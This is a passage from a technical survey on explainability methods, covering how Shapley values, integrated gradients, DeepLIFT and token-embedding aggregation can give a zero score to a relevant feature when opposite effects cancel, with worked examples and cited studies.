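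*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of value function should depend on the purpose. For applicants who wanted to know why a model had made its prediction, interventional scores were the better guide to changing that prediction. In a gene-expression study, observational scores recovered more of the relevant features when the model was sparse and linear. Interventional scores did better there with a model that spread its weight over correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) objects to both versions, because the observational one requires a further model of how the features are related and the interventional one evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. It accepts that observational credit for an unused feature can help expose a proxy, as in redlining. For detecting whether a model depends on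 a feature, though, the example $x_1 - 2x_2$ is strong evidence against the observational version.

### Correlated features that cancel each other

Correlation can also make two features' effects cancel when an analyst scores them together. In *Joint Shapley Values*, Harris, Pymar and Rowat (2021) extend the Shapley value to sets of features added at the same time. They tested the function $x_1 + x_2$ on 50 observations with features between 0 and 1. With independent features, the pair's average absolute score was 0.061. When they set $x_2 = 1 - x_1$, so that the function always equaled 1, the pair's score fell to 0, while each feature alone scored 0.122.

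Harris and colleagues call this a cancellation effect. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 1 for every observation, so replacing both values with those of another observation never changes the output, although replacing only one does. For $x_1 - x_2$, the same correlation has the opposite result, an "enhancement effect" that raises the pair's score from 0.062 to 0.098. Harris and colleagues caution that neither effect identifies a unique cause, since changing the function can change the scores in similar ways even when the features are independent.

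Opposite effects can also cancel in measures of predictive power. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) studies targets of the form $X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2$, a family that includes $m$. With $c = \sqrt6$ and a correlation of 0.5, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. Two independent features that simply add up would give the same figures. The correlation makes the features redundant, which exactly cancels the extra information the pair gains from the interaction. These figures measure how well the features predict the target across the data, not the features' scores for any one prediction.

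### Is the reference part of the question?

Merrick and Taly think the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference. To find out why grading software gave an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that received an A− instead of with all essays. On this view, two different scores for the same feature answer two different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, likewise conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the reference with the scores. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) gives the same advice for models of physical systems, where a reference of zero can be an ordinary state, as with heat, or can stop a fluid from flowing, as with permeability.

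Critics consider the choice of reference largely arbitrary. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) says that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attribution. *FRInGe* (2026) makes a similar complaint about integrated gradients and describes a common remedy, averaging over many references. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one reference, but it also adds positive and negative scores together, so it can create cancellation that a single well-chosen reference would avoid.

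An analyst who uses the data as the reference usually works with a sample of it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained the same predictions five times, with a new sample of 100 reference rows each time. For a neural network trained on a large credit data set, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between runs. On two smaller data sets, the feature that usually ranked first did so about 96–97% of the time. Some of the variation may come from the sampling of feature sets, which the experiment did not fully control. Summarising the references by a few cluster centres made the runs agree more closely, but often changed the top three features from those obtained with the full data. This summary still produces one average, whereas Merrick and Taly keep the scores for each group separate.

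The two views conflict less than they seem to. A score has no meaning without a reference, so its dependence on one is not a defect. *RelShap* (2026) adds that choosing between the training data and the full data makes little difference when their distributions match. But the critics are right that the dependence is a problem when the reference is a software default or goes unreported. Even a clearly stated reference does not prevent cancellation, because comparing a prediction with a whole population still produces an average, in which opposite-sign effects can cancel.

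A narrow reference group can also hide a feature's effect. A doctor interested in exercise can sensibly compare older men only with other older men, but that comparison is useless to an auditor who suspects that the model uses sex. Everyone in the comparison is male, so sex scores zero every time, however strongly the model depends on it, and neither the spread nor the grouping of the scores can reveal the effect.

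## Is a zero Shapley value for a relevant feature an error?

Some critics say a zero score for a feature that matters proves that Shapley values are unfit to explain predictions. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) made this case in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* by comparing the scores with a definition of relevance taken from logic.

Under their definition, a set of an input's features guarantees the prediction if fixing those features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take. A guaranteeing set is minimal if dropping any one of its features destroys the guarantee, and a feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set. Without minimality, every feature would count as relevant, since all the features together always guarantee the prediction.

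Relevance can also be described in terms of changes to the input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal group of features that can alter the prediction when they change together. A group is minimal if leaving out any feature would make the rest unable to alter the prediction. A feature can therefore be relevant even if changing it alone never alters the prediction.

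### A switch that scores zero

One of their examples has three binary features, and feature 1 works as a switch between the other two:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} x_2 & \text{if } x_1 = 1, \\ x_3 & \text{if } x_1 = 0. \end{cases}$$

| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the input is $(1, 1, 1)$, the output is 1, and all eight possible inputs are equally likely. The features are therefore independent, so the interventional and observational value functions agree.

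| Features kept | Average output | Do they guarantee the output 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | No |
| 1 | 1/2 | No |
| 2 | 3/4 | No |
| 3 | 3/4 | No |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Yes, minimal |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes, minimal |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | Yes, not minimal |

The minimal sets are $\{1, 2\}$ and $\{2, 3\}$, so all three features are relevant. The SHAP value of feature 1 is nevertheless zero.

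| Features already kept | Weight | Change when feature 1 joins | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | +1/4 | +1/24 |
| 3 | 1/6 | −1/4 | −1/24 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If only feature 2 is fixed, setting feature 1, the switch, to 1 raises the average output from 3/4 to 1. If only feature 3 is fixed, the same setting makes the classifier ignore feature 3, and the average falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Feature 1 has no main effect at this input, and its interactions with features 2 and 3, $+1/4$ and $-1/4$, cancel.

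### Why the contributions must have both signs

In a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, where every input has some probability of occurring, a relevant feature can score zero only through cancellation. Suppose that the prediction is 1 and that feature $i$ belongs to a minimal set $X$. Keeping all of $X$ guarantees the prediction, so $v(X) = 1$. Without $i$ the guarantee fails, which means that at least one input matching the rest of $X$ has output 0. That input pulls the average below 1, so

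$$v(X) - v(X \setminus \{i\}) > 0 .$$

Feature $i$ therefore makes at least one positive contribution. All the Shapley weights are positive, so the score can be zero only if $i$ makes a negative contribution to some other set. For a prediction of 0, the same argument holds with the signs reversed. In the example, the $+1/4$ comes from $X = \{1, 2\}$.

The argument requires the prediction to be the highest or lowest possible output, because an average equal to the prediction rules out variation only in that case. For example, a model might return its single feature, which takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 equally often. At 0, the feature is relevant, but its only marginal contribution is the prediction minus the average output, $0 - 0 = 0$, because the outputs $-1$ and 1 cancel in the average over references.

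### How often does it happen?

Huang and Marques-Silva enumerated all 65,536 functions of four binary features and checked each at its 16 inputs for four kinds of mismatch between score and relevance. They found examples of all four.

| Mismatch at one or more inputs | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
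| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% |

Cases can count toward the first row without any cancellation, because a SHAP value also reflects what a feature does at other inputs. The larger shares in the table are therefore poor evidence of how often opposite effects cancel. The third row is better evidence, but its 11.90% counts every function with a zero at even one input. The enumeration found 43,008 such zeros among about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, so at most about 4% of the combinations had one.

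Cancellation can also distort a ranking without producing any zeros. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree that returns 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1. At $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ the output is 0, and the only minimal set is $\{2, 3, 4\}$, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 has the largest score, 0.172, against $-0.120$ for each of the others. The absolute values of the weighted contributions sum to 33/192, or 0.172, for every feature. Feature 1 ranks first only because its contributions all have the same sign, while some of the relevant features' contributions cancel.

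To show that zeros also occur in larger functions, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, extend the switch to any odd number of features from three up. The switch now chooses between two copies of the same function, each with its own features, and both copies receive the same values at the explained input. Exchanging the two copies in any set of kept features gives a set of the same size, and therefore the same weight, but the switch's contribution to it has the opposite sign, so the two contributions cancel. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) uses the same pairing, in which each set has a unique partner.

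This construction proves that such functions exist, but not that they are common. It yields at least $2^{2^{(n-1)/2}} - 2$ functions of $n$ features. For $n = 5$, that is 14 of the more than four billion possible functions. The true number may be much larger, since Huang and Marques-Silva describe their bounds as loose.

There is less evidence from trained models. In six classifiers built from decision trees on benchmark data, Huang and Marques-Silva found no relevant feature with a score of zero at any of the 3,200 possible inputs. However, irrelevant features outranked relevant ones at 3.1% to 59.4% of the inputs, depending on the data set.

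In a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, a relevant feature had a Shapley value of zero at two of the 768 possible inputs. The feature was the zone where the patient lived (rural, peri-urban or urban). At both inputs, petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin) were enough to guarantee the prediction. Zone was relevant only because it belonged to another minimal set of features that guaranteed the prediction, along with age, seizures and headache. Seizures and headache scored just 0.0016, so a reader who overlooked zone would have missed very little.

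### The case for the zero

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores are meant to divide credit, not to detect dependence. At $(1, 1, 1)$ the switch classifier's output is 1/2 above its average, and features 2 and 3 receive 3/8 and 1/8 of that difference. Adding the switch raises the value in some orders and lowers it by the same total amount in others, so its share is zero. Giving it a share would take credit from features 2 and 3, which Shapley's axioms forbid because only one division satisfies them once the value function is fixed. The axioms include the dummy property, which gives a zero score to any feature that never changes the value, but they don't include its converse, so a feature with a zero score can still affect the output.

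The zero also agrees with what happens when only the switch changes. At $(1, 1, 1)$, flipping feature 1 makes the classifier return $x_3$ instead of $x_2$, but both are 1, so the output stays the same. Across all eight inputs, feature 1 has a score of zero at the four where $x_2 = x_3$, and a score of $1/4$ or $-1/4$ at the four where flipping the switch changes the output. Feature 1 is relevant at all eight, so in this example the SHAP value is a better guide than relevance to whether the switch made a difference in a particular case.

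Relevance depends on a guarantee that must hold for every possible combination of the remaining features, however improbable. A single exception breaks the guarantee, so a feature that matters only in one rare combination is just as relevant as one that decides almost every case. A yes-or-no property like this is a poor basis on its own for ranking features.

### What the early literature promised

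Huang and Marques-Silva reject the reply that credit and relevance are simply different measures. They cite a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, which used Shapley values to explain classifiers seven years before SHAP. According to that paper, a feature that has no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of zero, and the contributions reflect every effect the features have on the output.

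The first statement is consistent with the counterexamples if "no influence" means that the model never uses the feature, because the statement is then just the dummy property. If "no influence" means irrelevance at one input, the first row of the table contradicts the statement. The second statement is harder to defend, since a contribution of zero does not reflect an effect. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the 2010 paper never defined "influence" or "effect", so they use the words' ordinary meanings. That seems fair, because most users of an explanation do the same.

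Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) give a better example for this purpose than their switch, which does nothing when flipped alone at the explained input. The example, from *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, is a regression tree without this weakness. It has two binary features and the following outputs:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

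At $(1, 1)$, the output is 1 and the average output is 3/4. Feature 1 contributes $+1/4$ when it joins first and $-1/4$ when it joins second. These average to a Shapley value of zero, so feature 2 receives the whole difference of 1/4. But feature 2 cannot affect the output while $x_1$ is 1, whereas changing feature 1 raises the output to 3/2.

The Shapley values correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average, but they are misleading as advice on what to change, because the credit goes to the one feature that would have no effect if changed. The cancellation is the same as in the function $m$ and does not require binary features or sudden jumps in the output. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with a continuous function of two features that each range from 0 to 2. At $(1, 1)$, feature 1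 alone guarantees the prediction, yet it scores zero because its contributions of $+1/2$ and $-1/2$ cancel.

### Changing the value function

Marques-Silva and Huang at first suspected that the Shapley formula counts some sets of features that an explanation should exclude. In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues instead placed the blame entirely on the value function. They kept the formula and replaced the average output with

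$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This way of scoring features comes from the study of voting power, where Shapley and Martin Shubik measured in 1954 how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature gets credit when it turns a set of features that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. Adding a feature can never destroy a guarantee, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1. Contributions therefore can't cancel, and a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

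For the switch classifier at $(1, 1, 1)$, feature 1 creates a guarantee only when it joins feature 2 alone. That case has weight 1/6, so feature 1's new score is 1/6. Features 2 and 3 score 2/3 and 1/6. In the regression tree, feature 1 scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

The repair removes much of the information people use SHAP for. The new scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also don't reflect the size of an effect. If a model's outputs were 0 and 1,000 instead of 0 and 1, the scores would be the same.

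For numerical outputs, an analyst must also choose a tolerance, the largest change in output that doesn't count. Suppose the tolerance for the regression tree is 0.5. The outputs 1 and 3/2 are then equivalent, so $x_2 = 1$ guarantees the prediction by itself. Feature 2 becomes relevant, and each feature scores 1/2. With any smaller tolerance, feature 2 scores zero. Because these scores depend on the tolerance, much as SHAP values depend on the reference, the analyst should report the tolerance used.

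A score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features can also be harder to compute than an ordinary SHAP value, because computing it reveals which features are relevant. Huang and Marques-Silva pointed out in 2023 that determining relevance is NP-complete for a class of Boolean circuits that has fast exact algorithms for ordinary SHAP values. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores for these circuits is therefore NP-hard, so no fast exact algorithm exists for them unless P = NP.

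They also tried a milder change, in which the value of a set is the probability that the prediction stays the same when only the features in that set are held fixed. This version needs only small changes to the SHAP software. On six small decision trees with several output values, the standard software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But for a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, the probability of keeping a prediction of 1 is the average output, so the switch still scores zero.

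For larger models, Létoffé and colleagues offer the nuSHAP tool, which estimates the guarantee-based scores and can check each guarantee against a finite sample of inputs. Checking against a sample is fast but weakens the guarantee. If no other input in the sample shares a feature's exact value, that feature counts as guaranteeing the prediction by itself, however little the model uses it.

In 2026 they compared the five features that nuSHAP and SHAP ranked highest on each of 11 data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small data set of iris flowers. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, but this fits the digits better than the irises. The comparison shows that the two tools often rank features differently, but it can't show which ranking is more useful, because nuSHAP is built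 on the disputed definition of relevance.

### A dispute about words and a dispute about use

The NeurIPS conference, which published SHAP, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence of SHAP that acknowledges its limitations but points to discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. They reply that popularity doesn't make a method rigorous, and they want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP.

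Citations are weak evidence that the scores mean what their readers think. But a counterexample undermines a particular study only if the study treated a low score as a sign that the model ignored a feature. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi et al., 2023) offers a more useful defence by proving that, for binary classifiers, a Shapley value sets an upper bound on the expected p-value of a statistical test of whether a feature is unimportant. A low upper bound is evidence that the feature matters, but a high one leaves the p-value almost unrestricted, so it is not evidence that the feature is unimportant.

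Both sides compute the same SHAP values and agree that a feature in a minimal set can score zero. They disagree partly about what "importance" should mean, which further calculation can't settle. Zero is correct if importance means a share of the difference from the average output, but wrong if it means membership of a minimal set.

The disagreement about how to use the scores is more substantial, because people act on these rankings. Suppose the switch is a loan applicant's sex, and the model requires men to have a steady job and women to own property. It approves a man who has both, and his sex scores zero. The zero is a fair account of his approval, since the model would also have approved a woman with the same job and property. But a regulator who took the zero to mean that the model ignores sex would be mistaken, because the model judges men and women by different rules.

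## When do gradients and path methods give zero to a feature that matters?

Shapley values compare a model's outputs with different sets of features in place. Gradient methods instead use the slope of the output with respect to each input, which suits neural networks because one backward pass computes all the slopes. These methods don't average over sets of features, but slopes can also have opposite signs, so a method that adds them up can give zero to a feature that matters.

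Three scores are in common use. For an input $x$ and a reference $r$, they are

$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad (\text{gradient}\times\text{input})_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

Gradient times input estimates how much the output would change if the feature went from zero to its actual value, assuming the slope at the input stays constant over that range. Attribution patching applies the same kind of estimate to activations inside a model. The last formula is integrated gradients, the averaged slope described earlier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it as one of the path methods, which add up slopes along a route from the reference to the input. According to Sarpong and Commey,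 it is still the most widely used path method. The integrated gradients scores add up to $f(x) - f(r)$, a property called completeness, which gradient times input generally lacks.

The function $m = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ separates the three. With the reference $(0, 0)$, where $m$ is zero, the scores are:

| Input | Gradient in $x_1$ | Gradient × input, $x_1$ | IG, $x_1$ | IG, $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
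| $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $(1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $(1, -1)$ | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

### Slopes that cancel along the path

The slope of $m$ in $x_1$ is $1 + 2x_2$. The path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, -1)$ passes through the points $(\alpha, -\alpha)$, where the slope is $1 - 2\alpha$. The slope falls from $+1$ to $-1$ and crosses zero halfway. The first half of the path contributes $+1/4$ to the score of feature 1 and the second half contributes $-1/4$, so the score is zero. If the terms are the contributions of the small steps along the path, the cancellation ratio is 1.

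This zero arises because, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ moved together, the change in $x_1$ first raised the output and later lowered it by the same amount. The feature $x_1$ still affects the output at $(1, -1)$, and the gradient of $-1$ describes that effect correctly.

At $(1, -0.5)$, by contrast, the gradient for feature 1 is rightly zero, since $x_1$ drops out of the formula there. Integrated gradients still give the feature a score of 0.5, because the slope is positive along the path until it reaches zero at the end.

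The integrated gradients in the table equal the SHAP values from the earlier sections because both methods split a simple product of two features equally. They can differ for other functions, such as $x_1 - 3x_1x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$, again with the reference $(0, 0)$. The slope in $x_1$ along the path is $1 - 3\alpha^2$, which integrates to zero, but the Shapley value of feature 1 is $-0.5$, the average of $+1$ and $-2$. A second method can therefore give a nonzero score to a feature that the first scored as zero, although it would not have helped with $m$.

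Raskutti and colleagues point out that the converse of the dummy property fails here too. A feature the model depends on can score zero because its positive and negative slopes can cancel. The sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues guarantees a nonzero score only when the input and the reference differ in a single feature and have different outputs. If the reference for $(1, -1)$ is $(0, -1)$, for example, only $x_1$ changes, its slope is $-1$ throughout, and it scores $-1$. Cancellation can hide a net change in the output only if at least one other feature also changes. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, describe the axiom more broadly, writing that it ensures a nonzero score for any feature the model depends on.

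The usual quality check doesn't catch the problem either. Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output and taking more steps if they don't. They found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%. At $(1, -1)$ the exact scores, 0 and $-2$, pass this check because they add up to exactly that difference. With $n$ steps and the slope taken at the end of each, feature 1 scores $-1/n$. This is $-1$ for a single step, the same as gradient times input, but $-0.05$ for 20 steps and $-0.01$ for 100, so a better approximation hides the feature more. Adding up the absolute values of the same slopes would give about 0.5 and reveal the cancellation.

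Salek and Enguehard propose an axiom against a different kind of cancellation, in which one feature's positive score offsets another's negative score. The axiom requires the absolute scores of all the features to add up to the absolute change in output. The misleading explanation at $(1, -1)$ satisfies it, since $|0| + |-2| = 2$. The one at $(1, -0.5)$ does not, since $0.5 + 1$ exceeds the output change of 0.5. To satisfy the axiom, they replace the straight line with a path that avoids steep regions of the model, and they report a proof that such paths succeed. The proof cannot cover every model, because for $2x_1 - x_2$, every path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ gives scores of 2 and $-1$, whose absolute values add up to 3 while the output changes by 1.

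Integrated gradients also gives zero to any feature whose value equals its reference value, because it multiplies the feature's average slope by $x_i - r_i$, which is then zero. In a photograph of black jets, with a black image as the reference, it scored the jets as unimportant even though they were the objects the model was classifying.

### Flat is not the same as cancelled

Many zero gradients involve no opposing effects at all. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

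$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would fall to 0 if $x$ did. This is saturation: the feature has already had its full effect, and a small change no longer matters. Integrated gradients with a reference of 0 give the correct total of 1, because the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half, and the feature moves by 2.

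Saturation can also hide a feature's importance when we change one feature at a time and watch the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output is $i_1 + i_2$ up to a ceiling of 1. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output drops only when both are set to 0. Integrated gradients give each input 0.5.

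The gradient of $m$ with respect to $x_1$ is zero at $(1, -0.5)$ because its two terms, 1 and $2x_2$, cancel there. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a slope of zero at one point from a function that does not depend on the feature anywhere in a neighbourhood of that point. Saturated functions such as the two above do not depend on the feature anywhere in such a neighbourhood, but $m$ does depend on $x_1$ near $(1, -0.5)$, since any change to $x_2$ makes the slope nonzero. Cancellation can therefore make a gradient zero too, even though a gradient involves no path.

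Integrated gradients fix saturation only if the path leaves the flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a network unit that outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold. If the reference and the explained input both lie below the threshold, every slope on the path between them is zero and so is the score. Smooth units produce scores near zero in the same way. The sum of the absolute slopes distinguishes this case from cancellation, because it is near zero on a flat path but 0.5 for $m$ at $(1, -1)$. The remedy is to choose another reference when the path is flat and to examine the separate parts when the slopes cancel.

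### RevealCancel and the minimum of two inputs

A feature can also reach the output by two routes inside a network, and the routes can cancel. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the minimum of two inputs as

$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \max(0,\, i_1 - i_2).$$

Suppose $i_1 = 3$ and $i_2 = 1$, with a reference of zero for both. The output is 1. Lowering $i_1$ to 0 would lower the output to 0, so $i_1$ matters. Yet gradient times input and integrated gradients both give $i_1$ a score of zero, because it is the larger input all along the path and the output there depends only on $i_2$.

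Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network layer by layer, using differences from the reference instead of slopes. Its Rescale rule multiplies all contributions to a nonlinear unit by the same factor. In the example, the unit $\max(0, i_1 - i_2)$ receives $+3$ from $i_1$ and $-1$ from $i_2$. Its output rises by 2, as much as its input, so Rescale passes both contributions on unchanged. The network subtracts this unit's output from $i_1$, so $i_1$ gets $3 - 3 = 0$ and $i_2$ gets $+1$.

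The RevealCancel rule handles the positive and negative parts separately. It asks what each part does to the unit when it arrives before the other and when it arrives after, and takes the average:

| Part | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+3$, from $i_1$ | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| $-1$, from $i_2$ | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The $-1$ has no effect on its own because the unit's output cannot go below zero. Now $i_1$ gets $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and $i_2$ also gets 0.5. In general, each input gets half the minimum.

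Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call it "somewhat subjective" whether the smaller input should receive all the credit or only half. If the question is which input to raise to increase the output, the smaller one deserves all the credit. But if importance means that changing a feature can change the output, a score of zero for the larger input is wrong.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" raises the more serious objection that DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network is implemented, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. Integrated gradients avoid this because they use only the function's gradients.

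RevealCancel is also less of a cure than its name suggests. Its averages are Shapley values for the two parts, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, so positive and negative effects can still cancel between the two orders. Suppose a network computes $m$ with squaring units, using the identity

$$2x_1x_2 = (x_1 + x_2)^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 .$$

At $(1, -1)$, the inputs to the unit for $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ are $+1$ and $-1$. Adding the $+1$ first raises the unit's output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, so its average effect is zero. The separate $x_1$ term contributes $+1$ to feature 1's score and $-x_1^2$ contributes $-1$, so the score is again zero.

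In experiments, RevealCancel recovered some effects that other methods missed. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of its tasks was to recognise sequences with binding sites for both GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins. In some of these sequences, gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule gave a clear TAL1 site a total score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did.

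The best results came from using RevealCancel only in the network's last layers and Rescale in the earlier ones. The earlier units detect patterns, and when one of them doesn't activate, the positive and negative parts of its input may be noise that cancels harmlessly. Treating the two parts separately would then assign importance to noise.

### Adding up the dimensions of a word

In language models, the features are usually tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents it. Gradient methods score each of these numbers, and the analyst has to combine the scores into one per token.

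Suppose a token's embedding has three dimensions, with scores of 0.8, $-0.8$ and 0.1. Their sum is 0.1. Their L2 norm, the length of the list treated as an arrow, is

$$\sqrt{0.8^2 + (-0.8)^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.14 .$$

The cancellation ratio is 0.94, and a token that ranks near the bottom by sum could rank near the top by norm.

For gradient times input, the sum still estimates how much the output would change if the whole embedding shrank to zero, so a sum of 0.1 means that this change would have little effect. But replacing the token with another word changes the dimensions in different proportions, so the 0.8 and the $-0.8$ may not cancel.

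The norm of the products has its own weakness, because the amount of cancellation across dimensions depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. For an embedding $(0.8, -0.8)$ and a gradient $(1, 1)$, the products are 0.8 and $-0.8$, with a sum of 0 and a norm of 1.13. If one rotates the axes of the embedding space by 45 degrees and lets the first layer undo the rotation, the model still computes the same function. But the gradient becomes $(1.41, 0)$ and the embedding $(0, 1.13)$ up to sign, so both products are zero, and so is their norm. The rotation doesn't change the sum of the products or the norm of the gradient alone, which measures how strongly the output can respond to a small change of the embedding in any direction.

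Early experiments favoured norms, though not in every case. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial shortcuts in three text datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments. A shortcut could be a made-up token that determined the correct label, a token that determined it only when another was present, or a pair of tokens whose order determined it. Models trained on these data scored nearly 100% on test sentences that only the shortcut could solve, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The first group of models had therefore learned to use the planted tokens, and a good attribution method should rank those tokens highest. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type.

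| Score per token | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean over dimensions | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input, summed | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

For BERT, a transformer model from 2018, the gradient norm was far better. For the LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word, gradient times input beat the norm in seven of the nine cases, tied in one and lost in one. Only the first two rows isolate the effect of reducing many dimensions to one score. The mean of a raw gradient is also a weak baseline, because it measures the effect of raising every dimension by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any natural change of word. The method in the last row also differs by multiplying by the embedding. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once.

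A cleaner comparison came from Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, who kept the method fixed and changed only the aggregation. They scored the words of English sentences and of their translations into four languages, reasoning that a faithful method should give matching words similar scores. For gradient times input, the rank correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For integrated gradients it rose from 0.19 to 0.61. (The mean ranks tokens exactly as the sum does, since every token has the same number of dimensions.)

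When Zaman and Belinkov instead deleted the highest-ranked words and measured the drop in the model's confidence, the gap between the mean and the norm almost vanished (0.29 and 0.31 with gradient times input). They blame the deletion test, which feeds the model unnatural sentences. Their own test also has a weakness, because scores can agree across languages for reasons unrelated to the prediction. For example, a norm of products tends to be larger for tokens with long embeddings, so if a word and its translation both have long embeddings, their scores will match whether or not the model relied on them.

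Results for larger models are inconclusive. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on prompts in which one example settled an otherwise ambiguous rule. The L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute values, tended to find that example more often than summed gradient times input, and integrated gradients did worst of the three on every task. On several tasks, no method worked well. Ye and colleagues suspect that the methods ranked this way because embedding length is uninformative in such artificial tasks and because the intermediate points on the integrated gradients path no longer present the task to the model. They don't attribute the ranking to cancellation.

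*GrAInS* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with integrated gradients the most reliable gradient method for finding the tokens to use in steering a model's output. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients were about equally good at identifying the key steps in solutions to mathematics problems. These results compare methods, so they are poor evidence on whether to sum the dimensions or take a norm.

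*DBR* (2025) uses the norm of integrated gradients to find shortcut words, while *ABLE* (2026) sums gradient times input to compare language models. *XU-RS* (2026) ranks tokens by their norms and uses the signed sum to check that the total is right. Using both is sensible because a norm doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the output, or whether the scores add up correctly.

Taking a norm also cannot undo earlier cancellation. With integrated gradients, the analyst adds up the slopes along the path for each dimension before taking the norm. A dimension whose slope runs from $+1$ to $-1$, as the slope of $x_1$ does in $m$, therefore contributes zero to the norm.

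## How do opposite effects across instances hide a feature?

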